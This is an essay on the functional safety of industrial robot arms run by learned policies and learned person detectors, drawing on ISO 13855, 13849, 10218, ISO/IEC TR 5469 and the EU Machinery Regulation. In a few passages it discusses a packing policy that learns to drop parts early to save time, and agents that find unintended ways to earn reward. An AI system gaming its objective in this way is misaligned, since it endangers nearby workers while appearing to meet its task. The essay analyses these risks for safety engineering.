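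The team recorded where people walked over several shifts and replayed those tracks against each possible field to find the one that would lose the least time. In one cell this reduced the inner field from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The results come from only two companies, and the team could not persuade any others to take part. Even these two were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment.

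Gains have been larger in the laboratory. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller that continuously recalculated its safety zones and cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. Tonola and colleagues report efficiency gains of up to 60% from letting the robot change its path as the person moved, so it could go round them instead of slowing down.

The largest difference comes from a simulation by Parma and colleagues, in which a robot moved objects back and forth for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. With the conventional speed limit, the robot averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps. With a controller that predicted the closest approach from the person's measured speed and acceleration, it completed 994. Part of that gain came from the fact that this controller, unlike the conventional one, could leave its path. It sometimes strayed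 so far that the team designed another version that stays closer to the path.

The prediction also assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, with an allowance of 0.25 m for errors. With the reaction time and deceleration in the study, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.55 s to stop. Somebody who starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s² covers about 0.45 m in that time, which is more than the allowance. The conventional method assumes from the start that the person is approaching at 1.6 m/s, which makes it slow but protects somebody who suddenly steps forward.

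### When the arm has learned its behaviour

The 1.09 m distance for the packing arm depends on the arm's top speed and how quickly the whole system can stop it, not on the arm's path. Suppose a safety function outside the policy keeps every part of the arm below 1.0 m/s, the integrator has measured the worst-case stop from that speed, and the system measures the distance to the nearest point the arm could occupy. Then 1.09 m is enough for a fixed program, a frozen policy, or an online learner trying a movement for the first time.

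Integrators usually want a shorter distance, and most ways of getting one add an assumption about what the robot will do.

One such assumption is that the arm will follow a known path. If an engineer has programmed the arm to stay on the far side of the bench, the integrator can measure the distance from there. A learned policy may move the arm across the bench in response to an unfamiliar camera image, so the integrator has to measure from the edge of the arm's reach. For the KUKA arm used by Svarny and colleagues, that adds the arm's full reach of 0.8 m to a separation distance of 1.17 m. A boundary enforced outside the policy reduces this added distance by limiting where the arm can go. Tracking the actual positions of the arm and the person also reduces it. The safety shield built by Thumm and colleagues recalculates at run time where both could be by the time the arm has stopped, and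 they report that such methods can let an arm keep working about 0.2 m from a person.

Many systems also use the arm's direction of movement. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) counts only the robot's speed towards the person, which is zero if the arm is moving sideways. This speed is correct when measured, but the policy can change the arm's direction before the brakes act.

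Suppose the packing arm is approaching the worker at 0.5 m/s. From that speed it can stop in 0.15 s, and the formula gives a distance of 0.69 m. If the policy accelerates the arm at 5 m/s² during the 0.1 s reaction time, the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s when braking begins and needs about 1.07 m. An engineer can check whether a fixed program ever accelerates towards the worker, but the integrator has to assume that a learned policy might do so at any moment. The current edition of ISO 13855 provides for this, since the formula Pilz gives for moving hazards includes a term for possible acceleration. The integrator can therefore still use a measured direction if the calculation adds the largest change in velocity the motors could produce before braking begins.

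If the online learner lifts two parts at once, the arm also takes longer to stop. With 20 kg of moving mass instead of 15 kg and the same braking force, it needs 0.4 s instead of 0.3 s, and the required separation distance grows from 1.09 m to 1.30 m. The scanner would still trigger a stop at 1.09 m, and the missing 0.21 m would use up the entire allowance for sensing errors. A weight check would catch this too, as would a safety function that limits the stopping time directly, if that function has the correct load.

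The way the arm holds a part can also bring the hazard closer to the worker. If the arm grips a long bracket by one end, the other end may extend 0.3 m towards the worker, and a system that measures distance only to the gripper will overestimate the gap by 0.3 m. With a fixed program, the integrator can see how the arm holds each part. A learned policy may vary its grip, so the safe choice is to add the length of the longest part the arm could pick up to the required separation distance.

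Finally, the arm can block the camera's view of the worker, which Svarny and colleagues warn can make their system misjudge the worker's position. An integrator can place the camera where a programmed arm never blocks it, but a learned policy may move the arm into postures the integrator didn't anticipate. Using several cameras, or a scanner mounted where the arm cannot block it, would make detection less dependent on what the policy does.

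### When the person detector has learned too

A camera system that measures the distance to a worker's hand, rather than to the edge of a zone, has to find the hand in the image. Neural networks do this well, so the protection may depend on a learned component even if the arm runs a fixed program. If the detector misses the hand, the system can measure a large distance when the hand is close to the arm, and a correct formula will then allow the arm to move at full speed.

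Bajrami and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their neural person tracker out of the safety system. The tracker only supplied data for proposed changes to the scanner's field, which a safety engineer had to review before anyone made them. A tracking error could lead to an inconvenient field, but the scanner would still stop the robot.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gave a neural network a more direct role. The robot inserted and soldered motor cables on a production line, without a fence and partly under learned controllers. The network used laser measurements to estimate which parts of the surrounding space were occupied. The robot stopped if anything entered its working area and slowed to 70% of normal speed if anything entered a border 0.3 to 0.6 m wide around the table.

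The system ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors. Even if the network made no dangerous errors in that time, the run would show with 95% confidence only that such errors occur less than about 0.6 times an hour. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would also cross the 0.3 m border in under 0.2 s. The team designed the reduced speed to keep any contact within force limits, but those limits do not prevent burns from a soldering iron. Kim and colleagues call their monitor a research prototype and do not claim it is a certified safety system.

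*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger attempt to quantify the risk. The system it describes estimates a person's pose from camera images, predicts their movement over the next 0.4 s and draws a sphere around each predicted joint position. The team sized the spheres using *conformal prediction*. They ran the predictor on recorded movements outside its training data, compared its errors with its uncertainty estimates, and enlarged the spheres until they contained the true position in 99.99% of cases. The typical sphere had less than a seventh of the volume that ISO's assumed human speed would require.

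The team then simulated how often a wrong prediction would lead to a collision that the safety check failed to prevent. They estimated a rate below 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is just within the range for performance level d, the reliability level that designers commonly aim for in collaborative applications. But level d also has requirements for the system's design that a single chain of cameras and software cannot meet.

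This guarantee holds only if new movements resemble those used to set the spheres. The calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another. On the test recordings, the spheres missed the true position 1.6 times in 10,000, against an intended 1 in 10,000. The system also has a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but it filtered out only 2 of 436 failed predictions in this test. The monitor may still help with images very different from the training data, but most of the dangerous errors occurred on inputs that seemed normal.

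### When people change how they move

People also learn. A worker who has seen the arm stop in time every day for months may stand closer to it, reach past it more often or hurry through the gap. The separation formula remains valid however often this happens, as long as the worker moves no faster than the assumed speed. But if somebody ran at 3 m/s straight towards the packing arm while it approached at 1.0 m/s, and the system reacted at exactly 1.09 m, the arm would still be moving at nearly 0.4 m/s when they met.

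A learned detector is more sensitive to people's habits, because its failure rate depends on how they behave. In the simulation by Thumm, Frei and colleagues, the person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes of each hour. Somebody who is comfortable with the arm, or whose job is to pack beside it, might spend half of every hour there. If the risk rises in proportion to that time, the failure rate becomes about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, more than ten times the upper limit for performance level d.

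A robot that keeps learning while it works gives the worker another reason to move differently. If the arm takes a new path in March, the worker will start reaching around it differently, and recordings made in January may no longer show how people move at that bench. The integrator would have to collect new recordings and set the spheres again, even if nobody had changed the detector.

A more cautious design uses the network only to find the worker's present position and calculates where the worker could go next from the speed ISO assumes. In the same simulation, this gave a failure rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, roughly a sixth of the rate for the learned prediction. The robot has to keep a larger distance, but the calculation stays valid when the worker picks up new habits, as long as the worker moves no faster than 2.0 m/s. The test data excluded all faster movements.

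## Safety-rated controllers and what it means to verify them

Force limits and separation distances protect the worker only if the arm slows down or stops when it should. To ensure that it does, robot makers add a second, much smaller control system that enforces the limits, rather than relying on the software that packs the parts. ISO 13849 defines how reliable the second system has to be.

### Keeping safety apart from ordinary control

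*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) divides a machine's control system into a large part that does the ordinary work and a smaller part that carries out the safety functions. On the packing arm, the ordinary part finds the next item in the camera image, plans a path and sends speed commands to the motors. The safety-related part consists of the sensors, logic and switches that stop the arm or limit its speed. Engineers call such a part *safety-rated* if they have designed and assessed it to a stated level of reliability.

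The ordinary part must not be able to interfere with the safety-related part. The surest way to prevent this is to run the two parts on separate controllers and program them with separate tools. Many companies prefer a single programming tool because it is cheaper, but that tool then has to stop ordinary code from overwriting safety variables.

Hauke and colleagues also rule out combining an ordinary signal with a safety signal through a logical OR. If either the scanner's signal or the task program's signal were enough to let the arm move, the task program could override the scanner. With a logical AND, the arm can move only when both signals are on, so the task program can hold the arm still but cannot override the scanner.

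### One protective stop, from scanner to brakes

A *protective stop* is a stop that a safeguard triggers automatically. Suppose the packing arm is moving at 1.0 m/s when the worker comes within 1.09 m, the separation distance for that speed.

1. A laser scanner keeps a voltage on two output wires while its field is clear. When it detects the worker, it switches both off.
2. Two processors in the safety controller each read the wires. If either processor finds a wire without voltage, it orders a stop.
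3. The motors brake the arm. The safety controller monitors the speed and cuts the power early if the arm does not slow down fast enough.
4. Once the arm is still, two heavy-duty switches called *contactors* cut the power to the motors. Springs close the brakes in the joints and hold the arm in place.

In the earlier calculation, braking starts after 0.1 s and takes 0.3 s. The arm stops when the wires lose voltage, so a cut cable or a dead power supply also stops it. The brakes work the same way, with power holding them open against springs that close them when it fails.

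Hauke and colleagues normally end the safety-related part at the switch that cuts the power, because most machines are harmless without power. A robot arm can still fall under its own weight, so its safety-related part also includes the brakes.

Elektor Magazine's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots* describes three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brakes the machine and then cuts the power. Category 2 brakes the machine and leaves the power on. An *emergency stop*, which a person triggers by pressing a red button, has to be category 0 or 1.

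The task program plays no part in the stop. It can go on sending speed commands, but the drives no longer carry them out.

### Two channels that check each other

The stop uses two wires, two processors and two contactors because any one of them can fail. One wire, one processor and one contactor form a *channel*, and either channel can stop the arm on its own. If one contactor welds shut, the other still cuts the power.

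The system also has to detect the welded contactor, because a second failure would leave the arm with no way to stop. The safety controller checks that both contactors have opened before it lets the arm restart. If one has not, the arm stays off until somebody repairs the contactor. *Diagnostic coverage* is the proportion of dangerous failures that such checks detect.

A rough calculation shows how much each measure contributes. Suppose a channel fails dangerously once every 50 years on average, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour.

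| Design | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| One channel | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two independent channels, no checks, averaged over 20 years | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two independent channels, checks that catch 90% of first failures | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last two figures are valid only if the channels fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both channels at once, such failures occur 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, about three times as often as all the others together. For example, Hauke and colleagues note that one voltage surge can disable two standard controllers that share a power supply. They recommend using different kinds of components in the two channels. They also warn that running a program twice on the same processor generally gives no protection if the processor fails.

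ISO 13849 sorts designs into five categories, which are unrelated to the three stop categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without checks. Category 2 adds test equipment that checks the channel regularly. In Category 3, no single fault can disable the safety function, and in Category 4, an accumulation of undetected faults cannot disable it either.

A Category 2 system can fail unnoticed between tests. The standard's simplified method therefore assumes that tests run either at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act or immediately each time it does. Contactors also wear out with use, so a designer has to estimate how often the arm will stop. A learned policy may trigger far more stops than expected.

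### Performance levels

ISO 13849 grades each safety function from a to e by how often it fails dangerously, meaning in a way that could stop it from doing its job. Another machine safety standard, IEC 62061, has a similar scale of *safety integrity levels* (SILs).

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure per … years of continuous running | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
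| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 | 3 |

In an international survey of 715 people in 2012 and 2013, 90% used ISO 13849. That standard covered hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical systems as well as electrical ones, whereas IEC 62061 covered only electrical systems until its 2021 edition.

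In a factory with 100 arms that each run 4,000 hours a year, a dangerous failure of one of the level d protective stops would occur between once every 2.5 years and once every 25 years. Such a failure injures somebody only if a person needs the stop before anyone notices the fault.

The designer finds the level a function needs by considering whether the injury could be permanent, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. If the arm could permanently injure a worker who stands beside it all day, the function needs level d when the worker has a real chance of getting out of the way, and level e otherwise.

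### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires

The 2011 edition required level d and Category 3 for the robot's safety functions in general. The 2025 edition sets different default levels for different functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the defaults in Part 2, including d for a protective stop and for reduced speed, and c for an emergency stop. A lower level is reasonable for the emergency stop because it backs up the automatic safeguards and works only if somebody reaches the button. Designers may depart from the defaults if they do a more extensive risk assessment.

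Nelson Shea counts more than 20 safety functions in Part 1, including stops, limits on motion and monitored standstill. Part 2 introduces a *normal stop*, which halts the arm without dropping its load, for example at the end of a shift. It is partly meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine shutdowns. IBF Solutions reports that the EU's Official Journal cited both parts on 7 September 2026, so a robot that complies with them now benefits from the legal presumption of conformity.

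Part 1 also divides robots into two classes, which *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes in detail. A Class I robot has moving parts of no more than 10 kg, cannot exceed 250 mm/s and cannot press with more than 50 N. That force is below the pain threshold of every body region in the study behind ISO's limits. The hardware must be unable to exceed these values even without a software limit. Because of these restrictions, the robot's safety functions need to reach only level b, which a single channel without checks can achieve.

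All other robots belong to Class II, including the packing arm with its 20 kg of moving structure. Their safety functions need level d with either Category 3 or a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The second option allows a Category 2 design, with one channel and regular tests.

Ferraro and colleagues warn that a Class I arm can limit the safety level of the whole application. Suppose a stop works only if both the arm and the gripper stop, and the arm fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour and the gripper 2 × 10⁻⁶ times. The combined rate is 7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, so the stop reaches only level b, even though the gripper alone reaches c. An integrator who needs a higher level has to improve the arm's safety function or add another one outside the arm.

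### Faults that have no failure rate

The failure rates in these calculations describe *random hardware failures*. Contacts weld and transistors burn out at unpredictable times, but across thousands of components they do so at a measurable rate. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or installation. It occurs whenever the conditions for it arise, until somebody corrects the mistake.

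The double load from the force calculations is an example. Both channels use the payload that the integrator set, so they calculate the same speed limit, which is too high for two parts. Cross-checking detects no fault, and the calculated failure rate is still within level d. Duplication would not correct a trained neural network's mistakes either, because two processors running the same network on the same image would make the same mistake.

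Nobody can calculate a useful failure rate for such mistakes in advance, so ISO 13849 requires a careful development process instead. Engineers first write a specification for each safety function, covering what triggers it, how quickly the machine must respond, what the safe state is, and what happens when the power fails or the machine restarts. Hauke and colleagues recommend that somebody outside the project review the specification.

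Software development then follows the *V model*, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Engineers test individual modules against the module design, the combined system against the system design, and the finished software against the original specification. This work is required to reach a given performance level, and a low hardware failure rate cannot make up for a bad specification.

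*Verification* of a safety function includes checking that it reaches the required performance level. *Validation* checks that the finished function meets its specification on the real machine. An engineer might walk into the scanner's field and measure the stopping time, then disconnect one wire or hold one contactor closed and confirm that the arm still stops.

This is feasible because a safety function depends on only a few conditions. The engineer can check it with the scanner's field clear or occupied and the speed above or below the limit, then repeat those checks with each likely fault. The packing policy responds to whole camera images, and there are too many possible images for anyone to check in the same way.

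The settings can also change after the tests. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* recommends comparing the *checksum* of the safety settings, a short code calculated from all of them, with its value at the last inspection. A different checksum shows that somebody has changed a setting, but a matching one does not show that the payload was correct.

### Manual mode and the enabling device

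In *automatic mode*, the arm runs its task program with all its safeguards active. Engineers switch to *manual reduced-speed mode* when they need to get close to the powered arm to program or adjust it. Some of the usual safeguards may be inactive in this mode, so two other safety functions protect the engineers instead.

The first keeps the arm at or below 250 mm/s. The second lets the arm move only while the engineer holds a switch, the *enabling device*, in its middle position. The arm stops if the engineer lets go or squeezes harder, because a startled person may do either. According to Ferraro and colleagues, Class II robots always have an enabling device, while the integrator of a Class I robot may have to add one.

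The low speed gives the engineer time to react. If the engineer takes half a second to let go, the arm travels 12.5 cm at 250 mm/s before it starts to brake, compared with 50 cm at 1.0 m/s.

OSHA requires the person programming the arm in manual mode to have control of it. An engineer who holds the enabling device while a policy explores can stop the arm, but has not chosen its movements and may not know what it will do next. Manual mode therefore gives less protection to someone training a policy on a real arm than to someone programming it.

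### What the accident record shows

Programming and maintenance account for many of the known accidents. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched national records of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. The records mention maintenance in 24 cases. Of the 17 that describe the maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

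The true share of maintenance deaths may be higher. Maintenance appears in the records of 42% of deaths from the first half of the period and 73% from the second, but the later descriptions are also more detailed. Layne believes the keyword search missed some deaths altogether.

OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than during normal operation. An older OSHA directive already described studies with this finding as recent, so the evidence probably concerns an early generation of robots.

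One accident in the manual happened without any component failing. A technician cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent the signal to continue, the robot resumed its program, and its arm struck the technician.

A conventional robot rarely hurts anyone in normal running because the fence keeps people out. People go inside mainly to fix or program it, so that is when most accidents can happen. In a collaborative application, the worker stands beside the arm during normal running. The older record contains little about that situation, and Layne notes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. The record therefore doesn't show that normal running is safe for everyone who works near a robot.

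*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 injury claims and classified 76% of them as involving collaborative applications. In about 85% of all the claims, the worker missed no more than seven days of work.

But the 76% is hard to accept as a measure of collaborative applications in ISO's sense. Reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences and treated tasks such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative. Fenced robots do all of these too, and the claims go back to 2001, 15 years before ISO/TS 15066 appeared. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar injuries, such as back pain from lifting parts, which stop functions cannot prevent.

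Records of severe injuries show a little more about what to guard against. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 severe accidents in the United States between 2015 and 2022. The 54 that involved stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The study recommends more detailed accident reports and sensors that can detect individual limbs.

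The injury record therefore gives good reason to protect people during maintenance and to guard against trapped fingers. It cannot show whether collaborative applications are safer than fenced ones, because these studies count injuries but not the hours people spend beside each kind of robot.

Online learning also blurs the distinction between programming and normal operation. An engineer can reprogram a conventional arm on site in manual mode, but an online learner changes its behaviour in automatic mode while the worker is at the bench, with no enabling device and no general speed limit of 250 mm/s.

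### A task program that nobody has to trust

Engineers do not normally build the task program to a performance level. It may contain bugs, misread a camera image or, as OSHA warns, call another program that moves the arm at a different speed. The standards therefore require safety functions that work whatever the task program commands, so they already protect people from a controller that nobody has shown to be safe.

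This is the main reason much of the existing protection can carry over to learning agents. If the company replaces the packing program with a frozen policy or an online learner, the scanner, safety controller and contactors can stay the same. The protective stop does not depend on the replacement being competent, or even on it having learned to avoid hitting people.

The protection works only if the controller cannot change the safety settings. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). If an agent can send commands over the robot's network, that is another reason to lock the safety settings.

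The integrator still relies on the task program when deciding which safety functions to install and what limits to set. The risk assessment starts from the intended use, which for the packing arm is placing parts of up to 5 kg into boxes. The integrator chooses a gripper for those parts and arranges the bench around the paths the arm will take. If the arm does something else, every safety function may work as specified and still fail to protect the worker.

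Suppose the packing policy learns to save time by releasing parts early and letting them drop into the box. The arm stays within its speed limit and stops whenever the worker comes too close. But a 5 kg part that falls half a metre reaches the bench with about 25 J of energy, nearly 50 times the energy of the arm at its force-limited speed of 0.26 m/s. A protective stop cannot halt a part that has left the gripper. With a fixed program, an engineer would have had to write the early release and could have considered where the part might land.

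The program's behaviour also affects how reliable the safety functions need to be. A worker's familiarity with the arm's path can justify requiring performance level d instead of e. Replacing the fixed program with a learned policy could make the path less familiar and so raise the required level to e, although ISO 10218-2 sets d as the default for a protective stop.

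## Where standards and law allow a learned component

A company can use machine learning in two places at the packing bench. A learned policy can move the arm while conventional equipment detects the worker and stops the arm. Or a learned component can be part of the safety system itself, for example by finding the worker's hand in a camera image. In 2024 ISO and the IEC, which writes international standards for electrical equipment, published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on both uses. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

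TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by how much it can affect a safety function and by how far engineers can assure it with known methods. It is an informative report, so nobody has to follow it, and it calls its classification table an example. The table is still worth applying because, as TR 5469 notes, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

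Six *usage levels* describe the AI's influence on the safety function. TR 5469 gives few examples, so the examples below apply its definitions to the packing bench.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the packing bench | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | A camera network that detects the worker and triggers the stop | Offline only |
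| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network that warns engineers about a worn brake | Offline only |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | A tool that generates the logic for the stop | Offline only |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A tool that proposes scanner fields for an engineer to review | Offline only |
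| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A packing policy that changes how often the arm has to stop | Offline only |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A packing policy fully separated from the safety functions | Offline or online |

The last column comes from two footnotes in TR 5469. At levels A1 to C, they allow only offline learning during development. The AI may keep learning in use only at level D, where segregation and control of its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function.

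The other half of the classification is the *technology class*. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component with existing functional safety standards. A Class II component needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For a Class III component, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

A component's class under TR 5469 depends on how well people can check it. If an engineer sets the parameters of a simple linear function by hand, existing standards apply and the function is in Class I. A function with machine-learned parameters can also be in Class I if engineers can analyse and verify the parameters afterwards. A deep neural network is usually too complex for that, so it is likely to fall into Class II or III, although the software library that runs it may be in Class I.

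At levels A1 to C, a Class II component must meet extra requirements suited to its level, and TR 5469 gives no acceptable way to use a Class III component. At level D, existing standards apply to the safety functions whatever the component's class, and there is no limit on how opaque the AI can be.

The table does not settle whether a particular network belongs in Class II or III. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. A company that puts its network in Class II therefore has to show that its additional methods are good enough. One such method is the statistical guarantee that Thumm, Frei and colleagues calculated for their person detector, but the guarantee holds only while people move much as they did in the recordings.

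### A learned detector that triggers the stop

A camera network that controls whether the arm stops belongs at level A1, as does the network that monitored the space around the soldering robot in the study by Kim and colleagues. Such a network must be in Class I or II and must stay frozen once it is in use.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, lists three ways to depend less on a single network. A conventional back-up can take over when a monitor detects a problem, a supervisor can restrict the network's outputs to a safe range, or several networks can vote. Voting helps most when different teams have trained the networks on different data, because two networks that learned from the same images may both miss a worker crouching behind a box.

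A learned detector can also supplement a certified safeguard. Suppose a certified scanner already stops the packing arm at the required distance, and a camera network slows the arm a little earlier. TR 5469 puts AI at level C if it clearly adds risk reduction and its failure is not critical. The network still has to be frozen, but if it misses the worker, the scanner stops the arm.

The software's level can change even if nobody modifies the network. After a year without trouble, the company might shrink the scanner's field because the cameras seem reliable. The worker then depends on the network for part of the required distance, which moves the same software from level C to level A1.

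An online learner does not fit the table in either role. If the detector kept learning from images of the bench, it could gradually start to treat a worker's grey gloves as background. This change would happen without anyone's approval, and the tests from January would not reveal it.

### A learned policy that moves the arm

A frozen packing policy behind independent limits may belong in level C rather than level D, because it can change the *demand rate*, meaning how often a safety function has to act. The one example that TR 5469 gives for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers this rate. If the safety system measures the distance between the arm and the worker, a policy that often swings the arm towards the worker will trigger more stops.

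The contactors that cut the power wear out faster when the arm stops more often. Suppose the arm runs 4,000 hours a year, a tenth of the contactors of one type fail dangerously within 1.3 million operations, and the integrator plans to replace them after that many operations.

| | Fixed program | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per hour | 12 | 120 |
| Stops per year | 48,000 | 480,000 |
| Time until replacement | 27 years | 2.7 years |
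| Mean time to a dangerous failure | 270 years | 27 years |

The last row uses the usual ISO 13849 estimate, ten times the interval in the row above. If the integrator assumed 12 stops an hour and the policy causes 120, the contactors will be overdue for replacement before the end of the third year.

With a frozen policy, the integrator can measure the demand rate during trials and choose suitable contactors. With an online learner, the rate may change later, for example from 12 stops an hour in January to 120 in March. The table therefore does not allow an online learner at level C, even though the learner has no part in deciding when the arm stops.

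### When the separation is real

Whether an online learner can pack parts at level D depends on what "no impact on the safety function" means. TR 5469 gives two examples of separation, a sandbox and a hypervisor, which both confine a program to its own part of a computer. On a narrow reading, the learner qualifies if it cannot change the safety controller's code, settings or inputs. On a broader reading, it must also not affect the safety function through the arm's physical behaviour.

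The narrow reading is too weak. When the packing learner starts lifting two parts at once, the arm needs more room to stop, and the scanner triggers the stop too late. A hypervisor can't prevent this, because the learner never touches the safety software. The demand-rate example also supports the broader reading, since a policy can cause extra stops without any access to the safety controller.

Taken to the extreme, however, the broader reading would leave level D empty, because any packing policy affects how the worker moves, and so how often the scanner detects somebody. For example, if the policy drops parts, the worker will reach into the scanner's field more often to pick them up.

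A workable test is whether every calculation behind the safety functions stays valid whatever the learner does. For the packing arm, that would require at least the following:

- The learner cannot write to the safety controller, and the controller does not use any payload or position value that the learner supplies.
- The gripper cannot lift more than 5 kg, so the stopping time that the integrator measured remains the worst case.
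- The separation distance allows for the longest part the arm could hold and the fastest change of direction the motors could produce.
- The integrator has chosen the contactors for a stated maximum number of stops an hour, and the arm locks itself out if it exceeds that number.

If all of these conditions hold, the learner can change the demand rate without invalidating anything, and level D is defensible. If any of them fails, the cautious choice is to treat the policy as level C and freeze it.

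Level D concerns only the learner's effect on the safety functions, so a learner at this level can still cause harm. If the policy drops a part, for example, a protective stop cannot keep that part from falling. Elsewhere, TR 5469 warns about random exploration and about agents that find unintended ways to earn reward.

Retraining the policy offline during the week and installing a new version every Sunday is easier to reconcile with the footnotes. Each new version is still a modification, so somebody has to analyse its effects before it goes into use. That analysis could be a short check that the separation still holds for a packing policy at level D, but for a detector at level A1 it could mean repeating much of the assessment every week.

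Another passage in TR 5469 is less strict than the footnotes. It says that developers consider self-changing systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C, which suggests that some such uses might be acceptable. A company could rely on that passage, since neither it nor the table is binding, but the company would have to convince an assessor without an established method to cite.

### What the other standards provide

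IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical and programmable systems in all industries, and its Part 3 covers software. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition recommends against AI above SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. A protective stop normally needs performance level d, which corresponds to SIL 2.

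IEC 61508-3 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its techniques for designing software architecture. Its "not recommended" rating applies to AI that corrects faults in a safety system, not to AI in general. It does not cover a network that finds people in images, and certainly not a packing policy outside the safety system. The rating is also weaker than a ban, because a designer may still use the technique after justifying the choice.

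The same list has an entry for *dynamic reconfiguration*, in which a system changes its own structure while running. TR 5469 interprets this to include a robot that adjusts its network's weights through its own learning, as the online learner does, and distinguishes it from regular updates that go through a managed process, like the Sunday update. The team that maintains IEC 61508-3 is reviewing both entries for the next edition.

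ISO 10218 offers less help. Part 1 of the 2025 edition has no clause or annex on AI or machine learning, and ISO lists neither among the main changes. The closest clauses cover setting the payload, setting the parameters of safety functions and limiting motion through software. They apply whatever software moves the robot, so manufacturers have to work out for themselves how the requirements apply to a learned component.

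An older technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), deals with learning in machinery more directly. It describes how a risk assessment can take account of machine learning that acts within specified limits. It excludes both learning systems designed to go beyond those limits and AI in safety systems, such as safety-related sensors. It would therefore cover a packing policy that stays inside fixed limits, but not the learned person detector.

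ISO and the IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. The German register entry for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, gives the part's title as "Requirements" and says that companies are to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a development tool.

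Part 3 of the specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples of application. It was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can change substantially before publication, so a company designing a learned detector cannot yet treat the specification as settled.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

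European law is more specific about learning in safety functions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the fifth is safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

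The sixth category covers machinery with such a system built in, and the outside assessment applies only to that system. The assessor is a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists procedures that include examining a sample of the product, approving the manufacturer's quality system and verifying a single unit.

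The Regulation originally set 14 January 2027 as its application date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed this to 20 January 2027. There is no transitional phase. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that manufacturers apply only the old Machinery Directive until 19 January and only the new Regulation from the next day.

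The fifth category clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in use and triggers the protective stop. It does not cover the packing policy, even if the policy learns online, as long as conventional equipment provides all the safety functions. It is harder to decide whether the category covers a person detector that learned during development and is now frozen.

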